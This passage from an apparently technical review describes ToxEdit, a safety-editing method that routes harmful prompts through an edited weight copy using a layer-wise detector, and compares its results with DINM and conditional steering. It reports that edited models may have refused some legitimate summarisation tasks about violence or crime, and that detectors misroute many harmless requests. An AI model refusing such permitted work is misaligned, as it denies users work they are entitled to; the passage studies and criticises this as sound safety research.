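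output = W m if the detector finds the input harmless, and W\* m if it finds the input harmful

where m is the vector of the layer's activations. In Llama-3-8B, the extra matrix has about 59 million entries, less than 1% of the model's parameters.

Building the system takes three steps:

1. Put a safety instruction before each of 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, run them through the model, and record the internal state at the last token in every layer.
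2. Train a linear classifier on these states for each layer and choose the layer where it works best. This was between layers 10 and 15, with an F1 close to 1.
3. Copy W in that layer and train only the copy, so that the model gives a safe answer to a harmful prompt.

The third step doesn't need to protect answers to harmless prompts, because the detector should keep those away from the edited copy.

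The table compares ToxEdit with DINM, which applies its edit to every input. The safe answers are responses to harmful requests from SafeEdit. Similarity measures how closely the edited model's answers to harmless requests match the unedited model's, with 100 as the maximum.

| Model | Safe answers: unedited | Safe answers: DINM | Safe answers: ToxEdit | Similarity: DINM | Similarity: ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
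| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.8% | 82.9% | 97.8% | 3.9 | 95.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 13.6 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.4% | 81.3% | 91.6% | 66.2 | 94.6 |

ToxEdit gave more safe answers than DINM in all three models and changed far fewer answers to harmless requests. Its scores on factual questions stayed within about 2 points of the unedited models'. Summarisation suffered more in Llama-2, where the score fell from 22.3 to 19.4, and in Mistral, where it fell from 18.9 to 17.8. In both models this was the lowest score of the four editing methods tested. Lu and colleagues suspect that the edited models refused some of these tasks. If so, the detector may have mistaken reports about violence or crime for harmful requests.

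ToxEdit preserves general ability almost entirely because its detector keeps most harmless requests away from the edited copy. When Lu and colleagues removed the detector from Llama-3 and sent every input through the edited copy, similarity fell from 95.4 to 6.7 and fluency from 8.07 to 2.47. The edit itself is therefore about as destructive as DINM.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the detector's errors. If harmless requests score 100 when they go through the original matrix and 6.7 when they go through the edited one, an average of 95.4 means that about 5% took the wrong route, because (100 − 95.4) / (100 − 6.7) = 0.049. When Lu and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 prompts from other sources, the model still refused nearly all attacks, but similarity fell to about 65. By the same calculation, more than a third of harmless requests took the wrong route. Lu and colleagues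 conclude that ToxEdit doesn't depend strongly on a particular training set, which is true of how well it refuses attacks but much less true of how well it leaves harmless requests alone.

ToxEdit has been tested on requests for help with crimes and similar harms, so its effect on insults and slurs is unknown. In RealToxicityPrompts, an innocent prompt can lead to an obscene continuation, and a detector trained on malicious requests may not trigger until the obscenity has appeared. Goyal and colleagues' conditional steering responds more directly to offensive language, acting only when a toxic feature exceeds a tenth of its highest recorded activation. In Gemma, this reduced toxicity nearly as much as constant steering did. It also depends on a detector, which uses features chosen for their response to profanity.

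Conditional editing also changes which users a biased detector harms. If a detector mistook African-American English for toxic language, speakers of the dialect would get the damaged version of the model while most other users kept the original. Average performance across all users might hardly drop.
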